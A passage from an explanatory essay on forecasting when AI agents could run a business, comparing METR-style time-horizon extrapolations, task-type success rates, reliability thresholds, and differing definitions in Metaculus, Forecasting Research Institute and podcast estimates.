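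In the same data, success rates vary widely by type of task within a single company. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. If the tasks were equally long and METR's typical curve applied, this gap would mean a 16-fold difference in horizon, or 16 months at four months per doubling. Agents also succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, against 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The rate for communication is mildly encouraging for a shop, where the manager spends much of the time writing messages. The results also suggest that software need not be the kind of work agents do best, so an offset could in principle be below one.

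Witkin would reject the formula altogether. He argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the human timings come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. If he is right, no offset can turn the software horizon into a date for other work. The only remedy would be to measure directly how well agents run businesses, over several lengths of operation and with several generations of models.

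### Disagreements about what counts

Published dates differ most when forecasters are predicting different events. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph with a 50% success standard does not address reliability at all, and that a software engineer's real job may include overseeing projects for months or years. He and an optimist could agree on every measurement and on the doubling time and still give dates two years apart. Under the half-life model, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds 24 months if task horizons double every four months.

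Ren and Khoja's 65% for 2028 and the Metaculus estimate of 2050 are harder to reconcile. Part of the gap must come from the definitions. The Metaculus question is about a company "openly run by an AI CEO", which requires shareholders who accept one and, in many countries, a change in the law, while Ren and Khoja's forecast requires only one willing owner. Both forecasts therefore depend on more than what agents are able to do. An AI might be capable of running a billion-dollar company a decade before any board appoints one, and the Metaculus date is not evidence against that.

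In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, if it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas running a shop takes only competence in perhaps a dozen kinds of work. These dates are therefore compatible with AI-run shops in the 2020s, but they don't support such an early date.

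When the hosts of Latent Space asked for a date, Petersson asked whether they meant when agents could run a business at all or when they could do it better than humans. One host wanted to know instead when people would use agents this way seriously to make money, rather than as a research experiment. Backlund said the date for running a business at all had already passed. The formula can't yet give a date for doing it better than humans, because nobody has measured the current horizon at running a business to that standard.
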